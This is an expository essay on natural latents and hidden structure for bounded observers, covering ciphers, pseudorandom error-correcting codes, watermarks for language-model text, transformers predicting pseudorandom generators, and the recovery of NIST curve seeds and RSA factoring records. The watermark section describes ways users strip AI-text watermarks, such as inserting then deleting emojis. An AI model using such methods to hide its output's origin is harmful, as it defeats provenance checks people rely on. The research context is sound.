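The same figure follows from entropy. The key K and the message M are independent and together determine the ciphertext C, while K and C together determine M. So H(K) + H(M) = H(C) + H(K|C), which rearranges to

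H(K|C) = H(K) + H(M) − H(C).

A ciphertext of n letters has at most 4.7n bits of entropy, so at least 128 − 3.2n bits of uncertainty about the key remain. A ciphertext much shorter than 40 letters therefore cannot determine a 128-bit key under any cipher that replaces letters with letters.

The figure depends on the estimate of English's redundancy. In a 1945 memorandum, Shannon used 0.7 decimal digits per letter, or 2.3 bits, which would make the distance 55 letters. His own example was a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, and he calculated that about 30 letters would determine the key. A preface to the memorandum on the website of the International Association for Cryptologic Research corrects his count of keys. The logarithm of 26! is about 27, not 20, which raises the answer to about 38 letters. The distance also depends on how the text is encoded. If a computer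 stores each letter as eight bits and encrypts those, each letter has 6.5 bits of redundancy, and the distance falls to 20 letters.

Forty letters of ciphertext, less than a line of print, nearly determine the key, because only about one wrong key would also decrypt them to English. But finding the right key may still take 2^128 trials.

### The key as a natural latent

Suppose someone encrypts two unrelated 100-letter English messages with the same 128-bit key. For each message, the cipher computes a stream of pseudorandom letters from the key and the message's number, then shifts each letter of the message by the matching letter of the stream.

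Mediation holds exactly because, once the key is known, each ciphertext depends only on its own message, and the messages are independent. Redundancy holds almost exactly because the expected number of wrong keys that fit a 100-letter ciphertext is 2^(128 − 320) = 2^−192. So the key is an approximate natural latent, with an error of less than 2^−191 bits.

Each ciphertext has 278 bits of entropy out of a possible 470, with 128 from the key and 150 from the message. The pair has 428 bits, so the two ciphertexts share 128. A bounded observer can't distinguish either ciphertext, or the pair, from random letters.

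If the two messages are about the same topic, the ciphertexts share more than the key. When the messages are independent given the topic and each one reveals it, the natural latent over the ciphertexts is the key and the topic together. An observer with unlimited computing time could recover both from either ciphertext, but a bounded observer without the key can recover neither. A theory that discarded everything hidden from bounded observers would therefore discard the topic along with the key, even though the topic is an ordinary summary of the messages.

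If the messages are instead independent strings of coin flips, they have no redundancy, and every key decrypts a ciphertext to an equally plausible message. H(K|C) therefore stays at 128 bits however long the ciphertext is, and the unicity distance is infinite. The ciphertexts are independent of each other and of the key, because each random message acts as a one-time pad for the cipher's own output. The key still satisfies the mediation condition but fails the redundancy condition, and the natural latent is a constant.

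Perfect compression would have the same effect, but real compression programs usually leave some redundancy. If they left a tenth of a bit per letter, 1,280 letters would be enough to determine the key.

Encrypting one random string twice with the same key, under different message numbers, gives an intermediate case. XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the string and leaves the XOR of two pseudorandom streams, which determines the key if the streams are long enough. This structure is exact, short and hidden, but neither ciphertext alone contains any information about the key. The redundancy condition therefore fails, so the structure is not a counterexample to the redundancy-based accounts.

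### Does noise destroy hidden structure?

A defender of those accounts could reply that keys and seeds are too fragile to count as summaries. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph. Almost any small patch of the bicycle shows it, so changing a few pixels would still leave the colour clear. But cryptographic functions are built so that a small change in the input scrambles the whole output, and it might seem that a little noise would erase whatever they hide.

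A 1,024-bit block of F still determines its seed after noise flips a tenth of its bits. The right seed's block agrees with the damaged one in about 922 places, while a wrong seed's block agrees in about 512. The chance that any of the 2^128 wrong seeds produces a block that agrees in 871 or more places is below 2^−260. Anyone given the seed can confirm the match at once. If the noise affects each block independently, mediation holds too, and the seed remains an approximate natural latent.

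Encryption does become fragile when it relies on fresh randomness. In a standard method, the sender picks a random string r for each message m and sends r along with m ⊕ Fₖ(r). If one bit of r changes on the way, the receiver applies Fₖ to the wrong input and gets nonsense. The sender could protect the ciphertext with an ordinary error-correcting code, which adds extra bits so that the receiver can repair mistakes. But those bits follow a pattern that anyone can check, so the result no longer looks random.

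### Pseudorandom error-correcting codes

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) shows how to get both properties at once, under certain hardness assumptions. Each run of the encoder produces a new codeword. Without the decoding key, no efficient test can distinguish any polynomial number of codewords from coin flips. With the key, a decoder recognises a codeword even after many errors and almost never accepts a string unrelated to the key. In the basic version, codewords carry no message, and the decoder reports only whether a string came from the encoder.

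The secret is a list of parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions, and a string passes if it has an even number of 1s at those positions. The key generator picks many random checks of t positions each, then picks g random strings that pass all of them. XORing strings that pass gives another string that passes, so the encoder XORs a random selection of the g strings. It then flips each bit with a fixed small probability and XORs the result with a fixed random string, which the decoder removes. Without the fixed string, a string of all zeros would pass every check.

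The decoder counts how many checks a string passes. An unrelated string passes about half. In a damaged codeword, a check still passes if an even number of its t bits have flipped. If each bit has flipped with probability p, that happens with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2.

For example, suppose a 20,000-bit codeword has 10,000 checks of ten positions each, and a tenth of its bits are wrong, from the encoder's own noise and later damage combined. About 5,537 checks pass. A random string passes 5,000, give or take about 50, so the decoder can easily tell the two apart.

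The choice of t is a compromise between tolerating noise and hiding the checks. Long checks lose their signal quickly as noise increases, because (1 − 2p)^t shrinks exponentially with t. But if t is small, an attacker can find a check by trying every set of t positions and looking for one that has an even number of 1s too often. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* that the most robust version of one image watermark used checks of only three positions, so its key can be recovered in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the codeword. Christ and Gunn make t proportional to log n.

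With that choice, the code tolerates any fixed fraction of flipped bits below one half, even if an adversary chooses which bits to flip, so long as the choice doesn't depend on the key. Randomly flipping half the bits would leave nothing to detect. A modified version also tolerates random flips combined with the random deletion of any fixed fraction of the bits short of all of them. It replaces each bit of the original codeword with a long random-looking block in which that bit is the majority value. The majority usually stays the same when some of the block is lost.

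The key in this example takes over a million bits to write down, so a single 20,000-bit codeword can't determine it. But a pseudorandom generator can expand the whole key from a 128-bit seed. Suppose that it does, and that g is 200. Each seed then allows 2^200 codewords before noise. Even with every way of flipping up to 11 per cent of their bits, the codewords of all 2^128 seeds together cover less than 2^−9,600 of the possible strings. A damaged codeword therefore almost certainly fits only the right seed. Separate codewords are independent given the seed, so the seed is an approximate natural latent over codewords with a tenth of their bits wrong. (These sizes keep the arithmetic simple and would not be secure.)

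### Assumptions and later codes

The main assumption is that learning parity with noise, or LPN, is hard. An observer sees a list of random strings, followed by either the XOR of some of them with a fixed fraction of its bits flipped, or a string of coin flips. LPN is hard if no efficient algorithm can tell the two cases apart. This assumption hides the codewords as long as the g strings themselves look random, which isn't obvious, since they all pass the secret checks.

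Christ and Gunn handle this in two ways. If g is only about log² n, the strings are so few that they are statistically almost the same as random ones, but LPN must then resist much longer attacks, up to 2^O(√n) steps on a problem of size n. If g is larger, attacks need only be ruled out in polynomial time, but for both LPN and a second problem, planted XOR. Planted XOR is the problem of detecting that somebody has made an otherwise random collection of strings pass a secret check. An early version of the paper assumed that planted XOR was hard for a range of sizes where it is easy. An anonymous reviewer noticed, and Christ and Gunn moved to a range that avoids the known attack. *Quantum Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) assumes that both problems are also hard for quantum computers.

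According to Christ and colleagues, all the codes proposed before December 2025 hid a pattern involving only about log n positions, so an attacker could find it by brute force in quasi-polynomial time, about n^(log n) steps. Their replacement takes an ordinary error-correcting code, secretly shuffles the positions, secretly relabels the symbols at each position and adds noise. They conjecture that the result looks random for a broad class of codes, and show that leaving out any one of the three steps makes the conjecture false in general. The new code tolerates a fixed fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even when they are made by an attacker with the key and unlimited computing power.

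That code needs a secret key for encoding. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs binary codes that also survive edits but have a public encoder, under the same assumptions as Christ and Gunn. The fraction of edits these codes tolerate shrinks as the codeword grows.

### Watermarks in text

Christ and Gunn designed their codes to watermark the output of language models. A language model writes by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) and randomly drawing a token according to them. Their watermark uses a codeword to make those random choices.

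In the simplest case, each token is a single bit, and the model gives probability p to a 1. Let x be the next bit of the codeword. If p is 0.3, the program writes 1 with probability 0.6 when x is 1, and always writes 0 when x is 0. Since x looks like a fair coin flip, a 1 still appears 30 per cent of the time, but the written bit matches x 80 per cent of the time. In general, the two disagree with probability |p − 1/2|, so the text is a noisy copy of the codeword. The detector runs the decoder on the text and doesn't need to know the prompt.

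No efficient test can distinguish watermarked text from the model's ordinary output, however many samples it is given. An earlier watermark, which used one fixed random string for every response, survived editing well, but the same words tended to appear in the same places in every response. Other undetectable watermarks depended on long unbroken runs of text. A user could remove them by asking the model to put an emoji at random places between words and then deleting the emojis. A watermark built on a code that tolerates deletions withstands this attack.

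The watermark is weakest in predictable text. Where the model gives the next bit a 99 per cent probability, the text and the codeword disagree 49 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Christ and colleagues put the entropy of realistic text at about one bit per word. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, found that watermarks based on parity checks fall short of the usual 128-bit security standard at practical sizes, and that ordinary model text has too little entropy for them. No watermark survives every attack, since a capable enough adversary can write a new response from scratch.

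Where the watermark works, it puts a hidden natural latent inside meaningful text. A large collection of watermarked essays shares a key as well as visible topics and style. If the essays are long enough, the key would count as a natural latent under a redundancy-based account, as would the topics and style.

### What is left of the reply

Codes of this kind seem to need stronger assumptions than hidden structure in general. In *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*, Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025) studied constructions that use a cryptographic tool only through its inputs and outputs and whose security proofs do the same. They proved that no such construction from one-way functions, public-key encryption or almost any other generic tool can tolerate a fixed fraction of random errors. A scrambling function helps only if the encoder and decoder give it the same input. Noise spreads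 the received string over so many possibilities that their inputs almost never match, except for inputs common enough to store in the key in advance.

One-way functions are enough to build a pseudorandom code if the fraction of errors shrinks towards zero as the codeword grows. Garg and colleagues credit this observation to Ghentiyala and Guruswami's *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024). The encoder writes many short blocks, each a random r followed by Fₖ(r), and the decoder needs to find only one undamaged block.

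A defender can fairly say that noise-tolerant codes are special. They rely on algebra that noise only weakens, such as parity checks, and on conjectures that are more specific than the existence of one-way functions and in some cases quite new, so it would be reasonable to expect them to be rarer than other hidden structure.

But this applies only when each sample uses fresh randomness that the decoder doesn't know. The numbered blocks of F tolerate a fixed fraction of errors using only one-way functions, because anyone with the seed can recompute each block and compare. Requiring summaries to survive noise would therefore still allow the seed, and would exclude only keys that the data barely determines. For example, a 45-letter ciphertext has about 16 bits more than it needs to determine a 128-bit key, and five wrong letters in unknown places would more than use up that surplus.

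## Seeds and keys that were later found

A pattern that people fail to see may still be visible to some bounded observer. The security definition for F covers all feasible tests, including those nobody has invented yet, whereas real observers have only the methods they know and the hardware they can afford. Some seeds and keys were found after being hidden for years, for quite different reasons.

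### Linear congruential generators

Gottesman's failed generator, which repeatedly replaced x by 13x + 11 modulo 16, belongs to a large family called linear congruential generators. They follow the rule

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m,

where a is the multiplier, c the increment and m the modulus. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, use an example with m = 2048, a = 293 and c = 1033. Starting from 1, it gives

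1, 1326, 431, 340, 301, 1162, 1531, 1104, 921, …

and visits all 2,048 possible numbers before it repeats.

Someone who sees only the first five numbers can recover a, c and m with a pocket calculator. The differences between successive numbers are 1325, −895, −91 and −39. Subtraction cancels the increment, so each difference is a times the previous one, plus some multiple of m. It follows that for any three successive differences, the first times the third, minus the square of the second, is a multiple of m. Here the two results are −921,600 and 26,624, and their greatest common divisor is 2,048, which is m. (In unlucky cases the divisor is a larger multiple of m, and a few more outputs are enough to find m itself.) The only multiplier that turns 1325 into −895 modulo 2048 is 293, and the increment follows from the first two numbers. With all three values, one can calculate every later number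 and every earlier one, because the rule is as easy to run backwards as forwards.

The starting number and the three constants are thus a natural latent over any two long enough stretches of the output, just as the seed was over two blocks of F. The definition applies equally to both, although finding the starting number and constants takes a few minutes and finding the seed would take billions of years.

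These generators also have a geometric flaw. If each number in the example is plotted against the next, all 2,048 points fall on ten parallel lines, because 7 × 293 is 3 more than 2,048, so 7xₜ₊₁ − 3xₜ always leaves the remainder 1,087 when divided by 2,048. In 1968 the mathematician George Marsaglia proved that every generator of this kind has a similar flaw. If n successive numbers are the coordinates of a point in n dimensions, all the points lie on at most (n!·m)^(1/n) parallel hyperplanes, where m is the modulus. For a modulus of 2³², triples of numbers lie on at most 2,953 planes, and groups of ten on at most 41 hyperplanes. Scientists had been using such generators in simulations for well over a decade before Marsaglia found the planes, which he did by mathematical proof rather than with a faster computer.

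### Networks that learned to predict them

Tao and colleagues gave the same problem to transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. For the modulus 2,048, they trained a network on 100,000 sequences and tested it on multipliers and increments absent from the training data. A network with one layer and one attention head (the component that draws on earlier positions in a sequence) was enough. Its accuracy jumped each time the number of visible outputs reached a power of two.

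The steps come from a weakness in the binary digits. When m is a power of two and the generator has its full period, the lowest k bits repeat every 2^k numbers, so the lowest bit alternates between 0 and 1. In the example, 1 and 921 are eight places apart, so both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8.

Tao and colleagues found that the network had learned this. Its internal representations grouped numbers by their remainders modulo 2, 4 and higher powers of two. Its attention head looked back by the largest power of two the sequence allowed and copied the low bits from that position. It used weaker attention to other positions to work out the high bits. When the researchers blocked every position except the one with the most attention, the network still predicted the low bits correctly but could no longer predict the high ones.

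A two-layer network reached 100 per cent accuracy on unseen multipliers and increments for moduli m up to 2³². The number of outputs it needed as input grew roughly as m^(1/4). The five-number calculation needs no more data as m grows, so the network evidently used a different method.

Unfamiliar moduli were harder and required networks with at least three layers. For moduli up to 2¹⁶, the researchers measured how many outputs the networks needed to see to reach 60 per cent accuracy. One attention head tracked the largest number seen so far, which gives a rough estimate of the modulus. To check this, the researchers ran the network on a sequence with modulus 2,048 but replaced that head's output with its output for a sequence with modulus 1,024. The network often began to predict numbers below 1,024.

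Permuted congruential generators are designed to fix the weak low bits of linear congruential generators. They run the same rule on a hidden state but output only a scrambled part of it. One small version has a 16-bit state. It XORs the state with a shifted copy of itself, keeps the lowest eight bits, and rotates them by an amount that the state's top three bits determine. A version with a 128-bit state is the default in NumPy, a widely used Python library.

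In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks on several of these generators with 16-bit states. A network trained on one type predicted nearly every number correctly after seeing 128 outputs. A network trained on all the types together predicted more than 90 per cent correctly after 512. Earlier published attacks required the modulus and multiplier in advance.

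The networks did well even when a plain congruential generator with a 16-bit state output only its top bit. By the 256th bit, the network's predictions were right 95 per cent of the time, so the sequence was far from pseudorandom.

But these generators are tiny. A 16-bit state, 16,384 valid multipliers and 32,768 valid increments give 2⁴⁵ possible settings, and a machine testing a trillion a second could try them all in about 35 seconds. Nobody gave the networks the formula, but they had an important clue because the more than 500 million numbers they trained on for the 16-bit generators all came from the right family.

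In tests with moduli from 2¹⁴ to 2²², the number of outputs needed for 90 per cent accuracy grew as half the square root of the modulus, or 1,024 outputs at the top of that range. From 2²⁰ upwards, training stalled unless it began with smaller moduli. If the same law held for NumPy's default generator, a network would need 2⁶³ outputs, or about nine billion billion.

Tao and Barkeshli found that numbers clustered inside the networks by the pattern of zeros in their binary form, a pattern that stays the same when the bits rotate. In the network that handled several types of generator, the middle layers separated sequences by the generator that produced them.

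### The seeds behind the elliptic-curve standards

A congruential generator also turned out to be the source of some of the most scrutinised constants in cryptography. ECDSA is a widely used method for signing digital messages. Its security depends on an elliptic curve, which for the best-known versions is the set of solutions to

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

where p is a large prime. Combining points on the curve is easy, and undoing the combination is infeasible for nearly all values of b, as far as anyone knows. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of curves with names such as P-256. Each came with a 160-bit number, also called a seed, and a hash function (a scrambling function whose output nobody can steer) turned that seed into b.

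The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. The hash function prevented the agency from choosing b directly, but it could have tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness only it knew about. People had reason to be suspicious because the agency had put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*).

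Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who produced the seeds in 1997 and 1998, remembered hashing a joke. His recollection was the best available clue, but it was misleading. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes him recalling that the message was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", probably with a counter attached. Searchers hashed such phrases and found no match. In October 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer.

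In October 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's AI model Claude found the origin of the NIST P-256 seed in under half an hour. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes the method. Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used a standard random number generator from a 1990s C library, and wrote a scanner to look for traces of one. In some of the published seeds, every 32-bit word began with a zero bit, which would happen by chance only once in 5,810 times. The C function lrand48, a linear congruential generator with a 48-bit state, would leave that trace because it returns only the top 31 bits of its state.

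The seeds of P-256 and the other curves over prime fields lacked this trace, because they contained only one byte from each output. For these, Claude used LLL, an algorithm that finds short vectors in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points. Successive states of a congruential generator lie on such a grid (Marsaglia's planes are slices through it), so the known bytes are enough to find the missing bits. Claude then ran the generator backwards. The standard way to start it puts a 32-bit number in the top of the state and a fixed 16-bit pattern in the bottom. The bottom 16 bits match that pattern only once every 65,536 steps, so few earlier states could be the starting point. For P-256, the right one was about 36,800 steps back, and its top 32 bits were a computer's clock time, in seconds since the start of 1970.

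Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program. It starts the generator from a clock time, takes 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and rejects each candidate that doesn't give a valid curve. Started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, it produces the published P-256 seed as candidate number 1,842. Describing the seed this way takes about 37 bits plus the program, instead of 160 bits. The chance that a random 160-bit string would match any state of a 48-bit generator is about 1 in 2¹¹², which rules out coincidence.

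The search space was small. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and every published seed for a prime-field curve was among the first 8,000 candidates of its run. Anyone who had guessed the generator and how the program used it could have checked all those possibilities in about 10¹³ steps, or three hours at a billion steps a second. Cook writes that the search needed a lot of brute force, and compares even thinking up possibilities to brute force at a higher level. But the check needed little computing power and LLL was decades old, so people had mainly lacked the right guess. Nobody explained the seeds for a quarter of a century, although they were never hidden from bounded observers in the formal sense.

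The finder could predict other published numbers too. A single run that began on 18 May 1997 produced the seeds of three 192-bit curves. Any one of the three can be traced back to the same starting time, and from there the program produces a list of five usable candidates that includes the other two. The starting time is therefore close to being a natural latent over the three seeds, though it doesn't determine which usable candidates the NSA would keep. Across all the runs, Valsorda counts 21 usable candidates, of which only ten appeared in a standard, and neither he nor Anthropic has found a rule that explains why the others were left out. Antipov (2026), in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, adds that the seed of another curve, B-163, remains unexplained.

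This makes deliberate sabotage much less plausible, though it doesn't expose anyone's private signing key. Valsorda cites a technique the NSA might have used to steer towards a hypothetical class of weak curves, which would have required about 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed. Even if the agency could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about 30 bits.

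### The RSA challenge numbers

An RSA public key contains a number N that is the product of two large primes, p and q. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so N determines p and q, and an observer who has N has all the data needed to find them. Someone who finds the primes can compute the private key, read every message encrypted with the public key, and forge the owner's signature.

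RSA Laboratories published a list of numbers, each the product of two large primes, and challenged the public to factor them. The largest factored by 2020 had 829 bits. According to *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026), Eric Lu announced on 3 September 2026 that he had factored one with 260 digits, or 862 bits. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit primes, which anyone can check by multiplying them together.

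Trial division, which tries one possible factor after another, would be hopeless at this size. The record-setters used the number field sieve, an algorithm from around 1990. Like several older methods, it looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. If N is 1,649, for example, 41² leaves 32 and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, the squares of 114 and 80 leave the same remainder, so 1,649 must divide (114 − 80) × (114 + 80). The first factor is 34, and its greatest common divisor with 1,649 is 17, which gives 1,649 = 17 × 97. For a large N, the sieve collects a vast number of remainders that have only small prime factors, then solves a huge system of linear equations to find a combination whose product is a square.

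The running time of the sieve grows roughly as

exp((64/9)^(1/3) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

which is slower than exponential growth in the number of digits but faster than any polynomial. By this formula, the 896-bit number was about seven times as hard as the 829-bit one. The team that set the 2020 record reported about 2,700 core-years of work on conventional processors. Weis's run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, which means that about 1,100 graphics processors were working at once. If the formula is roughly right, each of them did the work of some 600 of the earlier cores.

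Most of the progress therefore came from hardware and from software that could use it. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring programs to graphics processors. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks the records, describes the 2026 results as "faster engineering, not a math break". The algorithm may also be improving. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

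Without any such improvement, the formula implies that a 1,024-bit number would be about 30 times as hard to factor as Weis's and take roughly 900 GPU-years, which is within reach of a large data centre. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2,048-bit number, the usual size today, is about 35 billion times as hard as the 896-bit one, which would mean about a trillion GPU-years.

Factoring one number also gives no direct help with factoring the next. Weis's two primes could be used to decrypt everything encrypted with that public key, but the sieve has to start again for any other 896-bit number. By contrast, someone who has worked out the constants of a congruential generator can predict all its future output, and the same calculation works on other generators of that kind.

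## What a learner with limited computing time finds

Suppose a learner studies pairs of blocks from F, each pair made with a fresh random seed, and looks for the best model it can run in a feasible time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines "best" precisely. Its definition divides the information in data into structure, which goes into the model, and noise, which the model can't predict.

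### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

A model in their sense is a program P that does two jobs within a time limit T. Given a string x, it outputs a probability P(x). Given random bits, it outputs a sample, and each string must come up exactly as often as its stated probability implies. Someone who has the model can encode x in about log₂ 1/P(x) bits. The model itself takes |P| bits, the length of the program. The best model P* for a random variable X minimises the average total,

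|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term, evaluated at P*, is the epiplexity S_T(X). The second is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X).

For n coin flips, a very short program that gives every string probability 2^−n is about as good as any, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy is about n. A string that is equally likely to be 0101… or 1010… has little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. Photographs of animals should have high epiplexity, since a good model of them has to encode a lot about how animals look, but shuffling the pixels leaves mostly noise.

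Finzi and colleagues prove that a secure generator's output looks like coin flips on both measures. Let G stretch k random bits to n bits, and suppose that no polynomial-time test has an advantage above ε. Then, for some constant c,

n − 2 − nε ≤ H(G(seed)) ≤ n + c and S(G(seed)) ≤ c + nε,

where H and S are the time-bounded entropy and epiplexity for polynomial time limits. The ordinary Shannon entropy of the same output is only k, provided different seeds give different outputs.

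The lower bound on entropy follows from a limit on how many bits any fast model P can save, compared with writing x out in full. P saves at least t bits if P(x) ≥ 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can be that likely, and a string of coin flips is one of them with probability at most 2^−t. Checking whether P saves at least t bits on x takes one run of P, so the check is an efficient test, and the generator's output passes it with probability at most 2^−t + ε. Adding these probabilities for t from 1 to n gives at most 1 + nε, which bounds the average number of whole bits saved. Fractions of a bit add at most one more, so the average saving is at most 2 + nε.

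The bound on epiplexity follows by subtraction. The coin-flip model has a total description length of n plus a constant, so the best model's total is no larger. At least n − 2 − nε of the best model's total is entropy, which leaves at most nε plus a constant for the program.

For two blocks of F, n is 2,048 and k is 128. If no feasible test has an advantage above 2^−49, then nε is 2^−38 and the time-bounded entropy is at least 2,046 bits, to within a tiny fraction of a bit. The seed alone has a time-bounded entropy of about 128 bits, so running F adds more than 1,900 bits, although a deterministic program can never increase Shannon entropy.

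Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method plots the network's loss (its average code length) during training and measures the area between the curve and its final level. On secure pseudorandom output, the loss would start near one bit per bit of data and stay there, so the area would be close to zero. When a transformer learns to predict a congruential generator, the loss falls and the area is larger. A second, more rigorous method trains one network on samples from another and adds up the differences between their predictions. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method gives feedback on each batch of data with little enough compute for a network to train on epiplexity directly.

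### Why the generator is not an allowed model

A short program could pick a random seed, run F and print the two blocks. Its samples would have exactly the right distribution. If models only had to produce samples, this program would be a perfect model of the data, and the theorem's conclusion would be false.

The program fails because it can't quickly compute a string's probability. The true probability of a 2,048-bit string is 2^−128 if some seed produces it and zero otherwise. Anyone who could compute this probability quickly could build a test that accepts a string only if its probability is above zero. The test would accept every output of F but only about one in 2^1920 strings of coin flips, so F would not be secure.

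Fortnow (2026) makes the same distinction between sampleable and computable distributions in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* In his definition, a distribution is computable if a fast program can add up the probabilities of all strings up to and including a given string in dictionary order. This is equivalent to computing the probability of each next bit from the bits before it. Language models work in much this way, one token at a time. Fortnow argues that the world produces data by sampleable or even more complex processes, while trained networks represent only computable distributions, so the networks have to treat whatever they can't compute as chance.

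His condition is slightly stricter than that of Finzi and colleagues. Take a one-way permutation f, which is a shuffling of the strings of some length that is easy to compute but infeasible to undo, and consider the pair (f(x), x) for random x. A fast program can sample such pairs and compute the probability of any given pair by checking whether the two halves match. But no fast program can predict the second half from the first, bit by bit, because doing so would invert f. Finzi and colleagues' definition therefore allows a model of pairs in this order, while his does not. Both definitions allow a model if the order is (x, f(x)).

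### The best computable model is close to uniform

Fortnow's theorem limits how far the learner's model can be from coin flips. Let D be the distribution of a secure generator's output, U the uniform distribution on strings of the same length, and μ an efficiently computable model. Suppose μ fits the data at least as well as coin flips do, meaning KL(D‖μ) ≤ KL(D‖U), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose also that μ gives every string a probability of at least 2^−q(n), for some polynomial q. Then KL(U‖μ) is negligible.

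The proof compares code lengths. Let a(x) = log₂ 1/μ(x) − n, the number of extra bits μ uses to encode x compared with the coin-flip model. Averaged over the generator's output, a(x) is at most zero, because μ fits that output at least as well as the coin-flip model does. Averaged over real coin flips, a(x) is exactly D(U‖μ), which can't be negative. If the two averages differed noticeably, a test that accepted each string with a probability proportional to its code length under μ would accept strings from the two sources at different rates. No such test exists for a secure generator, so both averages are negligibly close to zero.

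The limit on small probabilities keeps the code lengths from growing too large for this test. Neural networks normally satisfy it because the function that turns their final scores into probabilities never outputs exactly zero. Without the limit, a nearly uniform model could assign probability zero to one string, which would make D(U‖μ) infinite. Fortnow mixes a tiny amount of the uniform distribution into such models and shows that the statistical distance between μ and U is still negligible.

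The two blocks of F are 1,920 bits from uniform in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but only an observer with unlimited computing time could tell. A computable model that fits the blocks at least as well as coin flips must itself be so close to uniform that even an unlimited observer could hardly tell it from uniform. A network trained successfully on F's output therefore doesn't contain a disguised version of the generator. It models the blocks as very nearly independent, and a constant is enough to mediate between them.

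### Data made with a single key

Both theorems average over random seeds, so the learner can't store the right one in advance. The results change if the seed is fixed. If the data is always the single million-bit string from the first example, a program containing the generator's code and the correct 128-bit seed can give that string probability 1. This program is a legitimate model, runs fast, and is far shorter than the string. The time-bounded entropy is then close to zero, and the epiplexity, which now counts the seed as structure instead of noise, is at most the length of the code and seed.

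Finzi and colleagues use fixed keys to prove that data with high epiplexity exists. Their data consists of pairs (x, F_K(x)), where x is a random m-bit string and K is the same m-bit key in every pair. Describing the data with a model that has K built in takes about 2m bits, half for the program and half for x. Any program that lacks the key can fit the data for only a negligible share of keys, because otherwise it would provide a test that breaks F. There are few very short programs, so for some keys none of them fits. The argument guarantees only that epiplexity grows at least as fast as log n, which is modest, and it doesn't identify the keys for which this holds.

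These definitions limit how long the model runs, but not how long it takes to find the model. Fortnow raises this as an open puzzle, using the example of a cipher-like permutation whose key could be among a network's weights. With the key, the network could compute the right probabilities quickly, but a training process that found the key would have broken the cipher. The practical estimates of epiplexity are less exposed to this problem because they include the computation spent on training, and they will count the data as noise if the network never finds the key.

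### Limiting the running time of programs

The programs version of natural latents uses Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. Replacing it with the time-bounded version, Kᵗ, which requires every description to run fast, doesn't remove the seed. A program that contains F's code and the seed prints both blocks quickly, so the blocks have a fast description of k bits plus a constant. For nearly all seeds, no description is much shorter, even if it may run slowly.

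The seed therefore still satisfies both conditions with a time limit. The only slow step is recovering the seed from a block, and neither condition requires that step. Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, has the same defect. Running for a million steps adds only 20 bits.

This repair keeps the seed, but the time limit also breaks the chain rule that the proof of equivalence relies on, so the proof no longer works. Time-bounded entropy doesn't obey the chain rule either. Finzi and colleagues show that if X is random and Y = f(X) for a one-way permutation f, the time-bounded entropy of Y plus that of X given Y exceeds the entropy of X plus that of Y given X by more than any fixed multiple of log n. Substituting time-bounded entropy into the original conditions would therefore make the measure of shared information depend on which part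 came first.

Another possible repair would apply the original conditions to the learner's best model instead of the true distribution. For two blocks of F, this gives the right answer, a constant. It fails when the parts are X₁ = x and X₂ = f(x). The best model is then exact, and in it f(x) determines x, so x still counts as information that X₂ contains even though nobody can extract it. A repair needs to limit the functions that compute the latent from each part.

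### A repaired definition

Cryptography has a version of independence for bounded observers. Dal Lago, Davoli and Kapron trace it to early work by Andrew Yao and a later study by Fay in *On Separation Logic, Computational Independence, and Pseudorandomness (Extended Version)* (2024). Two variables are computationally independent if no efficient test can distinguish the pair from two truly independent variables. For example, a message and its ciphertext are computationally independent if the pad used to encrypt the message comes from a secure pseudorandom generator, although the generator's short seed makes them statistically dependent.

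Combining this idea with efficient extraction repairs the definition of a natural latent. No version of this definition appears to have been published, so the derivation below is new and has had no outside review. A variable L is an efficient natural latent over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions.

- Efficient redundancy: there are efficient functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal L, except with probability at most δ.
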